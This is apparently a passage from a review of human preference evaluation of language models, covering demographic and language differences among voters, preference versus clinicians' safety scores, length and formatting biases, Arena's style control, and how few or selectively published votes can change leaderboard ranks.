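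Two other studies found little effect of demographics. *HumT DumT* (2025) used the PRISM data to test whether some groups prefer answers with a more human-like tone, and found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas, found broadly similar rankings for ages 25 to 64, with larger shifts only in groups with fewer than 200 evaluations. These results are compatible with HUMAINE, because people of different ages might agree about tone or advertising ideas and still disagree about whole conversations.

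There is stronger evidence that preferences differ between language groups. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided Arena votes by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two randomly chosen language groups would prefer different models. On the five most disputed pairs, the figure was 42% to 47%. For example, when comparing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the generally stronger Opus 4 Thinking, speakers of other languages favored Gemini much more than English speakers did. Chance probably inflates these figures because they come from the most extreme pairs. However, information about language groups also helped Khalaf and colleagues choose models that did better on votes they had set aside, which noise alone would not explain.

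That still doesn't establish that people who speak different languages have different tastes. A model may write better English than Polish, in which case a bilingual person would prefer one model in English and another in Polish. Arena's public data can't distinguish these explanations because, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't record who cast each vote.

Moondra and colleagues go further and argue that most voters fall into a few clusters. They found five rankings that together "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a high enough chance of winning, and only one of the five needs to cover each vote. This test is weak because two rankings in exactly opposite orders, with large gaps between the models, would cover every vote, even if the voters had tossed coins. High coverage is therefore not evidence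 that five groups of like-minded people exist.

### Users against outside evaluators

The person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it, while an outsider has to guess. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), an earlier study of dialogue systems, three outsiders rated how satisfied they thought the user of a search assistant was. In about a third of conversations, the user's own rating matched the minority of outsiders rather than the majority.

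Studies of pairwise comparison show a smaller gap. For *VisionArena* (2024), which collects users' votes on conversations about images, PhD students rejudged a sample of the comparisons. On 100 items with three student judges each, students agreed with users 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time when ties were excluded. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. Students disagreed with one another almost as often as they disagreed with users, so most of the disagreement can't be attributed to the change of judge. Rankings based on the two groups' votes had a Spearman correlation of 0.87, although the students' ranking was based on only five comparisons per pair of models.

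*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) asked people to set tasks for two AI agents that browse the web and vote for the better one. Outsiders then rejudged 25 of these comparisons from the same recordings. Their majority verdict matched the user's on 63.2% of tasks, and individual outsiders agreed with one another 57.6% of the time. Without ties, these figures rose to 100% and 83%, so users and outsiders apparently differed over when to call a tie, but not over which agent was better. The sample is tiny, though, and some tasks may have dropped out even before the researchers removed ties, since 63.2% equals 12 out of 19 and isn't a possible share of 25.

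*SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers to scientific questions, had reviewers check 133 of its users' votes. The reviewers called 73.7% clearly reasonable and 9.0% incorrect. For the other 17.3%, they accepted the vote but thought a different one would also have been justified. This test is more lenient than judging the answers afresh, because a reviewer may accept a vote they would not have cast themselves.

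A user might choose differently on a second look, so a mismatch with an outsider doesn't prove that the outsider misunderstood the user. For comparison, researchers need to know how often users repeat their own choices.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

Researchers can ask evaluators to imagine different kinds of users instead of recruiting them. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), crowdworkers read profiles of real survey respondents and guessed which of two answers each person had given to an opinion question. The majority of three crowdworkers was right on 190 of 300 questions, or 63.3%, where random guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 got 187 right. When the crowdworkers were confident, they were right 71% of the time, but they were confident on only 42 questions. Evidently, it is hard to predict a particular person's opinions from a demographic profile.

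In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to comparisons of language models. They described four imaginary programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and gave each a set of weights for qualities such as clarity and fit with their way of working. LLM judges then compared solutions to programming problems on behalf of each programmer. If only one solution was correct, it won automatically; otherwise, the winner depended on the weighted qualities.

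| GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Prompts rewritten for the character | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |

With the original prompts, changing only the imagined user completely changed which model was preferred. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its answers like a tutor. When the prompts stated what the imagined user wanted, GPT-5.1 adapted its answers and the users' preferences differed less. Much of the apparent conflict between users therefore came from prompts that left out what each user wanted.

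Real beginners and experts are unlikely to differ this much. The researchers wrote the characters and chose the weights, and an LLM judge may turn "beginner" into a caricature. The human check was also very small, with six graduate students judging 32 comparisons on behalf of two of the characters. On the original prompts they agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time, but the researchers had selected shorter items on which at least two LLM judges already agreed. Only eight comparisons used personalised prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call those results inconclusive. The students were also imagining a beginner, so their agreement with the judges can't show what real beginners prefer.

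### Error or information

The traditional view of disagreement between evaluators is that each item has one correct verdict and anyone who departs from it has made a mistake. Another view is that people disagree because they differ or because the item is ambiguous, and that a majority vote discards this information. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces how the second view gained ground in research on language data. For instance, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people judging whether one sentence follows from another kept disagreeing as the number of ratings grew, and concluded that noise couldn't fully explain the disagreement. Persistence alone would not show this, because if everyone errs 20% of the time, the minority will settle at 20% however many people vote.

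The number of votes per item limits what we can learn from a disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that when three evaluators rate an offensive post, a 2–1 split may reflect different standards or one person misreading the post. Even well-intentioned people with clear guidelines agreed poorly about answers to open-ended questions in a small study for *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). A site that removed visitors for disagreeing with others would therefore remove sincere voters along with careless ones.

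If evaluators disagree because some of them make mistakes, the goal should be a single ranking that averages out those mistakes, and the best evaluators are the most accurate ones. The judgment of an expert who notices a false claim that others missed should then be given more weight.

If disagreement reflects different needs, a single ranking describes the average preference of a particular mix of people. A different mix can produce a different winner, so researchers have to decide whom the ranking should represent. Petrova and colleagues, for example, weighted their results to match the US and UK censuses. This makes the choice explicit, but a 60-year-old reading the leaderboard still sees a ranking based mostly on the preferences of other age groups.

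The best model for Kirk and colleagues' US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four answers. They argue from this that no single model will satisfy everyone, but the figure is also compatible with everyone having the same preferences. If a model beats each of three equally good rivals 71% of the time, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to four options gives it a 45% chance of coming first. Its wins and losses could depend on how the models answered each prompt, without any lasting difference between people.

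Separate rankings for each group make sense when a judge's group predicts their verdict. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that preserving individual views is most valuable when disagreement has structure. There is fairly good evidence that verdicts differ by language and age, though prompts may explain part of the difference, and weak evidence that they differ between crowdworkers and experts.

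Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the ranking with a set of models chosen to protect the group it serves worst. Suppose one group prefers A to B 60% of the time, and another prefers B to A 70% of the time. If the first group makes up 70% of voters, A wins 51% overall but only 30% in the second group. B wins only 40% in the first group. Picking A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time wins at least 43.3% in both groups against either model, counting a model against itself as 50%. On Arena data divided by language, a similar calculation without protection for the worst-served group selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the version with it selected a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The method protects only the groups that researchers have defined, and a user who knows which language they will use would do better to consult the results for that language.

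## Checking preferences against correctness, safety and style

Someone who picks the longer of two answers may want the extra detail, which is a matter of taste, or may take length as a sign that the answer is right. The second reason is a bias if longer answers are no more accurate. The votes look the same either way, so researchers need a separate measure of the answers, such as a fact check or a safety score, though that measure can have faults too.

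### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave two groups of crowdworkers news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and the other marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

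The error marks were not fully reliable either. As a test, the researchers included some answers to a different prompt. Being off topic does not make an answer's statements less true, but crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers. This suggests that a bad overall impression affected their judgments of accuracy.

The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers found more. The researchers acknowledge that their check was not neutral, because they knew what they were looking for. But if they had simply been stricter than the crowdworkers, the gap between their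 counts should have been similar for every tone.

Researchers can check preferences more cleanly against errors they plant themselves. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and LLMs compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

### Clinicians' choices and their own safety scores

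In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected preferences and safety scores from the same people. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries judged answers from 13 language models on MOOVE, a clinician-led evaluation platform. The prompts included patient cases, treatment questions and medical images. Clinicians chose the better of two answers 26,804 times without seeing the models' names. They also scored answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria, where −1 or −2 meant a clinically meaningful problem.

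For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could set a clinician's choice against the same clinician's scores for both answers.

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Equal scores | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

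In Elhassan and colleagues' study, clinicians preferred the safer answer in 93% of comparisons where the harmlessness scores differed, and the more accurate answer in 97% of those where the accuracy scores differed. The researchers nevertheless conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, stressing that the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness in 46% of comparisons. In most of those comparisons, the two answers had equal harmlessness scores, so the clinician had to choose on some other ground. Many votes therefore contain no information about safety, but few favour the more dangerous answer.

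Even these figures may make the clinicians' choices look better than they were. Someone who likes an answer may score it higher on everything, as the crowdworkers seem to have done with factual errors. Scores from a second clinician who didn't know the first one's choice would be a better test, but they would be noisy, because clinicians agreed only moderately about harmlessness and less about accuracy.

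A preferred answer can also be unsafe because both answers in the pair are unsafe. In total, 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (ECGs) failed on accuracy or harmlessness. If failures were independent, both answers would fail in about 81% of pairs, and in those pairs even a perfect judge would have to prefer a failing answer.

This matters for rankings. GPT-OSS-120B came first by preference, but clinicians gave it a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place and 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B in eleventh. Across the 12 models with published results, the rank correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is only about 0.06. (Elhassan and colleagues print −0.64 beside their plot, but the failure rates in their table don't produce that figure.)

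The weak correlation is hard to interpret because the models did not answer the same cases. Five models read ECG images, and their failure rates for accuracy ranged from 26% to 42%. The rates for the other seven ranged from 0% to 18%. Harder cases raise a model's failure rate but do not necessarily lower its preference score, because its opponent answers the same cases. The two rankings could therefore differ even if clinicians always chose the safer answer.

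Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the choices from two sets of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. It was 0.55 for accuracy and harmlessness scores, 0.59 for length, clarity and completeness, and 0.73 for all the features together. They describe the second set as surface features that slightly outweigh safety. But the two sets overlap heavily in what they predict, since 0.55 and 0.59 add up to far more than 0.73. Completeness is also hardly a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous.

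They propose reversing a vote whenever the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This would change at most 6.1% of votes in the 5,168 comparisons, and it would not address pairs in which both answers fail. To find those pairs, researchers would have to report failure rates, preferably with every model answering the same cases.

### What an overall preference can confirm

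Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, reversed the check and used people's preferences to test a benchmark. The benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, has an LLM judge grade long research reports on four metrics:

- answer recall, the share of the expected points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of its paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of its citations that support the claims they accompany
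- citation recall, the share of its claims that the citations fully support

Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, taking about 45 to 50 minutes per set. This gave 600 pairwise comparisons, each with verdicts from two experts.

The benchmark matched the experts better on whole systems than on single reports. Kendall's tau was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for reports, rising to 0.60 and 0.36 on comparisons where both experts agreed. Without one system, Elicit, the system-level tau was 0.70, or 1.00 where the experts agreed. But the researchers left Elicit out after finding that it caused much of the disagreement, and a ranking of five systems has only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems changes tau by 0.2.

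Overall preference was a poor test of the separate metrics. If experts prefer a report that scores lower on answer recall, the metric may be wrong, or the experts may care more about something else. Hwang and colleagues therefore had experts judge each quality directly, on 20 questions close to their own fields.

| Benchmark metric | Agreement with experts' overall preference | Agreement with experts' judgment of that quality |
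|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The answer recall metric would have looked useless if judged only against overall preference, but it matched experts' judgments of recall much better. There were only 60 comparisons, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Citation precision showed no such improvement, possibly because the experts and the LLM judge had checked different claims. When both checked the same claims in a follow-up, they agreed 75% of the time.

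The experts were an imperfect standard, since two of them gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55.0% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as a disagreement. The benchmark's overall score matched an expert 51.6% of the time, almost as often as a second expert did. Experts also weighed the qualities differently, and fact-checking can't settle these differences of taste. One person's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

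### Length, formatting and tone

Longer answers usually win. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), based on comparisons inside a chat application, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors to a conference and a website compared models that AI agents had trained. When voters picked a winner, they chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

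These figures overstate the effect of length if better models also write more. To separate length from model strength, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, included each model's identity in their analysis of 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. This let them test whether longer answers won more often than their models' strength alone would predict.

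| One standard deviation more of | Increase in the odds of winning | An even contest becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

Long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text, so it is hard to separate the effect of any one feature. In a slightly larger set of votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text raised the odds by 27% when they considered it alone and by 19% when they accounted for other formatting. The 11% figure also accounts for length and language.

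Preferences also vary with tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an LLM to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them. A rude answer is appropriate when the prompt is "roast me", so we can't tell whether a preference for a tone is a bias without looking at the prompt.

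Scale AI found that users favoured slower answers, and suggested that users take the wait as a sign of careful thought. The report has no separate measure of whether the slower answers were better.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations allow a more direct check, because someone can open the source and see whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, an LLM read the cited pages and labelled each one as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

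Users favoured answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and, by nearly the same amount, answers with more irrelevant ones (0.27). In an otherwise even contest, an increase of one standard deviation in either kind would raise an answer's chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users, which is plausible because few people are likely to open every link before they vote. But the votes are observational. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind, so users may have been rewarding the additional claims. An LLM also assigned the labels, and it may have called a page irrelevant when it supported the claim indirectly. An experiment that replaced good citations with irrelevant ones in the same answer would test this conclusion directly.

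### How style control works

Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it on Arena, where it has been the default view since May 2025. It starts by measuring the difference in length between two answers:

relative difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

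Dividing by the total gives a 20-token gap more weight between short answers than between long ones. The normalized difference is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS does the same for the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text, then standardizes all four differences to put them on a common scale.

The differences then enter the Bradley–Terry formula next to the models' scores. With length alone, it becomes

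chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + g × z)))

Here z is the standardized difference in length and g is the effect of length. g and all the models' scores are estimated together from the same votes, and they can be separated because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often when they write more than usual, g is positive. A model's score is then its strength against a rival whose answers have the same style.

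Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points. A's answers have 600 tokens and B's have 400, so the difference divided by the total is 0.2. If the standard deviation of that ratio across all comparisons is 0.25, z is 0.8. LMSYS estimated the length coefficient g at 0.249, so length adds 0.8 × 0.249 = 0.2 to A's log odds of winning, or about 35 points. Style control therefore cuts A's lead to about 35 points, and A would win about 55% of the time if both models wrote equally long answers.

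In LMSYS's data, length mattered far more than formatting, which had three coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. Adjusting for style hardly affected some models but moved others a long way.

| Model | Ranking | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | Arena, 2024 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena, 2024 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Arena, 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | Arena, 2024 | 6 | 18 |
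| Claude 3 Opus | Arena, 2024 | 16 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Showdown, 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | Compar:IA, 2026 | 3 | 24 |

The sites adjust for different things. Scale AI's adjustments include loading time, while the Compar:IA figure is adjusted for formatting but not length. When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

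The method can also handle other influences. In May 2026 Arena found that visitors favoured the answer on the left in comparisons it had created from ordinary chats. They also favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each effect. Correcting for position is uncontroversial because being on the left can't make an answer better, whereas length and formatting can affect its quality.

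### When style is part of the answer

Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a long answer may be long because it explains its reasoning. If such answers win because they are more useful, style control will attribute the win to formatting or length rather than to the model, as LMSYS acknowledges. The votes don't show how much of the advantage of longer answers comes from useful content. If half of it does in the example above, the adjustment should remove about 17 points instead of 35, and A's true lead is 53 points.

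In *RSI Arena*, one model's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 after an AI agent trained it further on people's votes. Even with style control, its rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below. The adjustment may have missed part of the effect of length, but the longer answers may well have been better, because a 61-token answer often leaves out something the user needs.

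Style control would be easier to defend if it brought rankings closer to independent measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that it did. Benchmarks are also an imperfect standard. In *RSI Arena*, one model's benchmark results dropped mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs could read.

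Removing style before people vote doesn't avoid the problem. Hwang and colleagues put all the research reports into the same format so that presentation wouldn't sway the experts. The experts ranked Elicit's reports lower than the benchmark did, and the researchers suspect their reformatting was partly responsible.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. People who use a chatbot see its answers with their formatting, so the raw ranking is a reasonable guide to which chatbot people like. The adjusted ranking helps show how much a model's position depends on style. If a model drops far in the adjusted ranking, that is a reason to check its answers for accuracy, but it isn't proof that people were fooled.

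### A bias that everyone shares

Evaluators can agree closely and still be biased, and a shared bias can even increase their agreement. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60 of 100 items, while B gives the longer answer on 70, regardless of which is better. One group of evaluators tries to pick the better answer and gets it wrong 20% of the time. Another tries to pick the longer answer and gets it wrong only 10% of the time, because length is easier to see.

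| | Judging by quality | Judging by length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two evaluators | 68% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| A's win rate | 56% | 34% |

The second group looks more reliable by both measures of agreement, yet it ranks the worse model first. Kappa can't correct for a habit that all the raters share. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, gives a stable preference for longer answers as an example of a consistent but wrong measurement. An LLM judge trained on such votes would probably confirm the wrong ranking.

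### Why studies find biases of different sizes

How much a bias affects the result depends on the prompts. In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.334 across all prompts but 0.156 for simple factual questions, where a short answer is often enough. Arena found that style affected votes on search models differently from votes on ordinary chat, and in August 2025 it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search.

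Differences in prompts may also partly explain why crowdworkers gave little weight to factual errors while clinicians nearly always preferred the more accurate answer. A mistake in a product description is hard to notice and rarely matters, while a wrong dose could kill someone. But the two studies also checked judgments differently. One compared crowdworkers' quality scores with errors marked by other people, while the other compared clinicians' choices only with the clinicians' own scores.

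Some of the differences come from measurement or chance. LMSYS found that length mattered far more than bold text, and Zilinskas and colleagues found the reverse, but LMSYS used relative differences and Zilinskas and colleagues used raw ones. In *RSI Arena*, the coefficient for bold text was 0.223 in the first round of votes and −0.007 in the second, but each round had only about a thousand votes and the two confidence intervals overlap. Using a coefficient from one site to correct the votes on another would be risky.

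The effect of answer length can differ enough between sets of prompts to change which model wins. Suppose model A would beat model B 56% of the time if their answers were equally long, but B's answers are longer by one standard deviation. With the coefficients from *Search Arena*, A would win about 52% of comparisons on factual questions and 48% on the full mix of prompts.

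## Public leaderboards: how few votes decide a rank, and how the votes were collected

Arena's visitors have cast millions of votes, but the order of two neighbouring models can depend on very few of them. Researchers have measured this by changing a small number of votes and recalculating the ranking. Others have studied how Arena obtained its scores, including which models it tested in private and how often it showed each model to visitors.

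### Finding the most influential votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes one would have to remove to put a different model first. Nobody can try every combination, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs and far more larger sets. Their method takes a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Take the two closest models on either side of a boundary, such as first and second place, and estimate each vote's influence on the gap between them.
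3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

If the order holds, the program moves on to the next closest pair. Because of this check, every reversal it reports is real. It can still miss votes that matter only in combination, so a reversal may take fewer votes than the program finds.

A simplified formula, with the opponents' scores held fixed, shows which votes matter most. Removing one vote changes a model's score by roughly

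change in score = (expected result − actual result) / sum of p × (1 − p)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result, p, is the model's predicted chance of winning that comparison. The sum covers all the model's comparisons.

Suppose a model has 2,000 comparisons and p × (1 − p) averages 0.2 across them, so the sum is 400. Removing a loss to a weak model that it had a 90% chance of beating raises its score by 0.9 / 400, or about 0.4 points on Arena's scale. Removing a win over the same opponent lowers its score by 0.1 / 400, or about 0.04 points, which is a ninth as much.

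### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues applied the method to several sets of votes and to two sports, where the "votes" are match results.

| Data | Who decided the winner | Removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Match result | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
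| Vision Arena (images) | Visitors | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | Visitors | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Match result | 6 | 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | Recruited evaluators | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The top two models in the Chatbot Arena data were both versions of GPT-4, and removing just two votes swapped their places. In each of those votes, one of them had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. One voter had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it preferred GPT-4's both times.

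Those two votes may have been careless, but removing them doesn't necessarily make the ranking more accurate. The method selected only votes that lowered one model's score. The model's rival probably had some strange losses too, and those stayed in the data.

Removing votes at random affects the top rank much less. When Huang and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, or about 575 votes, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first 97% of the time. In every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials that removed 1% at random.

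These figures also show roughly how close the top two were. The standard error of the gap between two scores is the typical error from having a limited number of votes. Removing a random share f of the votes typically moves the gap by √f times its standard error, or a tenth of a standard error when 1% of the votes are removed. To stay first in 77% of such removals, the leader must have been about 0.07 standard errors ahead, and the 97% figure implies about 0.06. Even if this small lead was real, a fresh sample of the same size would put the same model first only about 53% of the time. The two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied, so it isn't surprising that two votes could separate them.

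The NBA result supports the explanation that close competitors can make a ranking fragile, even when no individual result is in dispute. Basketball scores don't depend on a rater's taste or attention, yet 17 games out of 109,892 were enough to change the top team.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it used experts and carefully written questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench with an LLM judge also needed a far larger share of votes removed than any of the voting sites. Wider gaps between the models probably matter more. Taking the second-place model out of the Chatbot Arena data raised the number of vote removals needed from 2 to 38, and taking out the models in second to fifth place raised it to 63.

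Percentages also exaggerate the contrast. The average model appears in a third of the votes in MT-Bench, which has six models, but in only about 3% of the votes in the Chatbot Arena data, which has 64. Most of the Chatbot Arena votes therefore have little effect on which model ranks first.

The dataset is also old and small. Arena had 9.2 million text votes in November 2026, about 160 times as many as the dataset, or 24 times as many per model. If the second-place model had an average number of comparisons, about 43,000, removing one upset would raise its score by about 0.02 points. Closing the 7-point gap to first place would take nearly 400 removals. New models usually have fewer votes than average, so the real number could be lower. Even 400 votes would be only 0.004% of the total, so the fact that removing a tiny percentage of votes can change a ranking is, on its own, weak evidence that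 the ranking is unreliable.

### What confidence intervals show and miss

Arena's confidence intervals already warn readers about near-ties, because models whose intervals overlap can share a rank.

Huang and colleagues repeated their test with these shared ranks. The group tied for first changed after they removed 29 votes (0.05%) from the Chatbot Arena data, 25 from Search Arena, and again 92 from MT-Bench with human evaluators. In Chatbot Arena, the removal added another model to the group, which is a smaller change than replacing the leader. Any rule with a cut-off will have some models close enough to it that a few votes can move them across.

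A lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. If two models are compared a million times without ties, a lead of 1,960 wins is just large enough to be significant at the usual 5% level. Removing 1,960 of the leader's wins, or 0.2% of the votes, would erase it. With 10,000 votes, a lead of 196 wins is just significant, and erasing it would take 2% of the votes. A larger dataset can therefore look more fragile in percentage terms even though it measures the difference more precisely.

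The intervals estimate how much the results would vary if Arena drew another random sample of similar votes. They don't show whether a few unusual votes decided the result or whether the votes share a bias. They can also be too narrow if the same visitors vote many times, because the usual calculation treats votes as independent. The removal test doesn't assume independence, and it identifies the most influential votes so that researchers can read them.

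### Reversing votes and adding new ones

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, reversed and added votes as well as removing them. On the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, their method changed first place with five removals, three reversals or nine additions. Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it has about twice the effect of removing it. In MT-Bench, they needed 92 removals or 46 reversals.

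Their search was sometimes much less efficient than that of Huang and colleagues. In WebDev Arena, it needed 179 removals, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that 18 were enough. The numbers from both papers are best read as upper limits on how many removals are needed.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which the lower of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other without their intervals overlapping. Across the datasets, this took on average about 13 times as many changes as reversing their order alone. For example, it took 19 removals instead of 2 for the models in 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data. Requiring that intervals not overlap therefore makes a ranking harder to overturn, but a few well-chosen changes can still do it.

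The ranking as a whole was more stable. After 30 targeted reversals, Kendall's tau with the original Chatbot Arena ranking was about 0.985, so around 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models had changed order. The same number of random changes barely affected the ranking.

### Careless votes

Real errors are unlikely to be the worst possible ones, but there may be many more of them. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* replaced some of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones, to imitate visitors who click without reading, and then followed three models from the middle of the ranking.

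| Model | Original rank | With 1% random votes | With 5% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

When 10% of votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Random votes do not favour a particular model on average, but each model had few enough votes for chance to change its rank. Together the three appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, which is fewer than about 1,900 each on average. If 190 of a model's votes are random, chance will typically move its score by about four points. That can move a model several places in the middle of a list of 64, though the effect would be smaller with Arena's present number of votes.

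The experiment doesn't show how much carelessness affects the real ranking, because nobody knows what share of visitors vote at random. It also treats the original votes as correct, although they must already contain some careless ones. The paper suggests detecting careless votes by checking whether many votes from one visitor imply a sensible ranking of the models. Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk, because people who can recognize a model's answers can vote for it regardless of the answers' quality.

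### Choosing the best of several private tests

A leaderboard can also mislead when every vote is sincere, if companies can choose which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues combined data on about two million Arena comparisons with votes they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They found that companies tested several versions of a model at once and that Arena published scores only for models the companies released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard.

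These counts are estimates, because the researchers identified each model's maker by asking the model. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome, and Arena had an interest in defending its methods.

Singh and colleagues report in the conference version of their paper that one company tested 27 variants before it released a model that ranked second. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena later acknowledged that Meta had also customized the listed version of Llama 4 Maverick to appeal to human voters, and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena added the downloadable version and promised to change its rules.

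Publishing only the best score inflates it even when all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the highest one usually belongs to a variant that was lucky. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

average excess of the best score = m × standard error

where m depends on the number of variants. For ten variants m is 1.54, so with a standard error of 10 points the best one scores about 15 points too high on average.

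| Equal variants tested | m | Excess if the standard error is 10 points | Excess if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |
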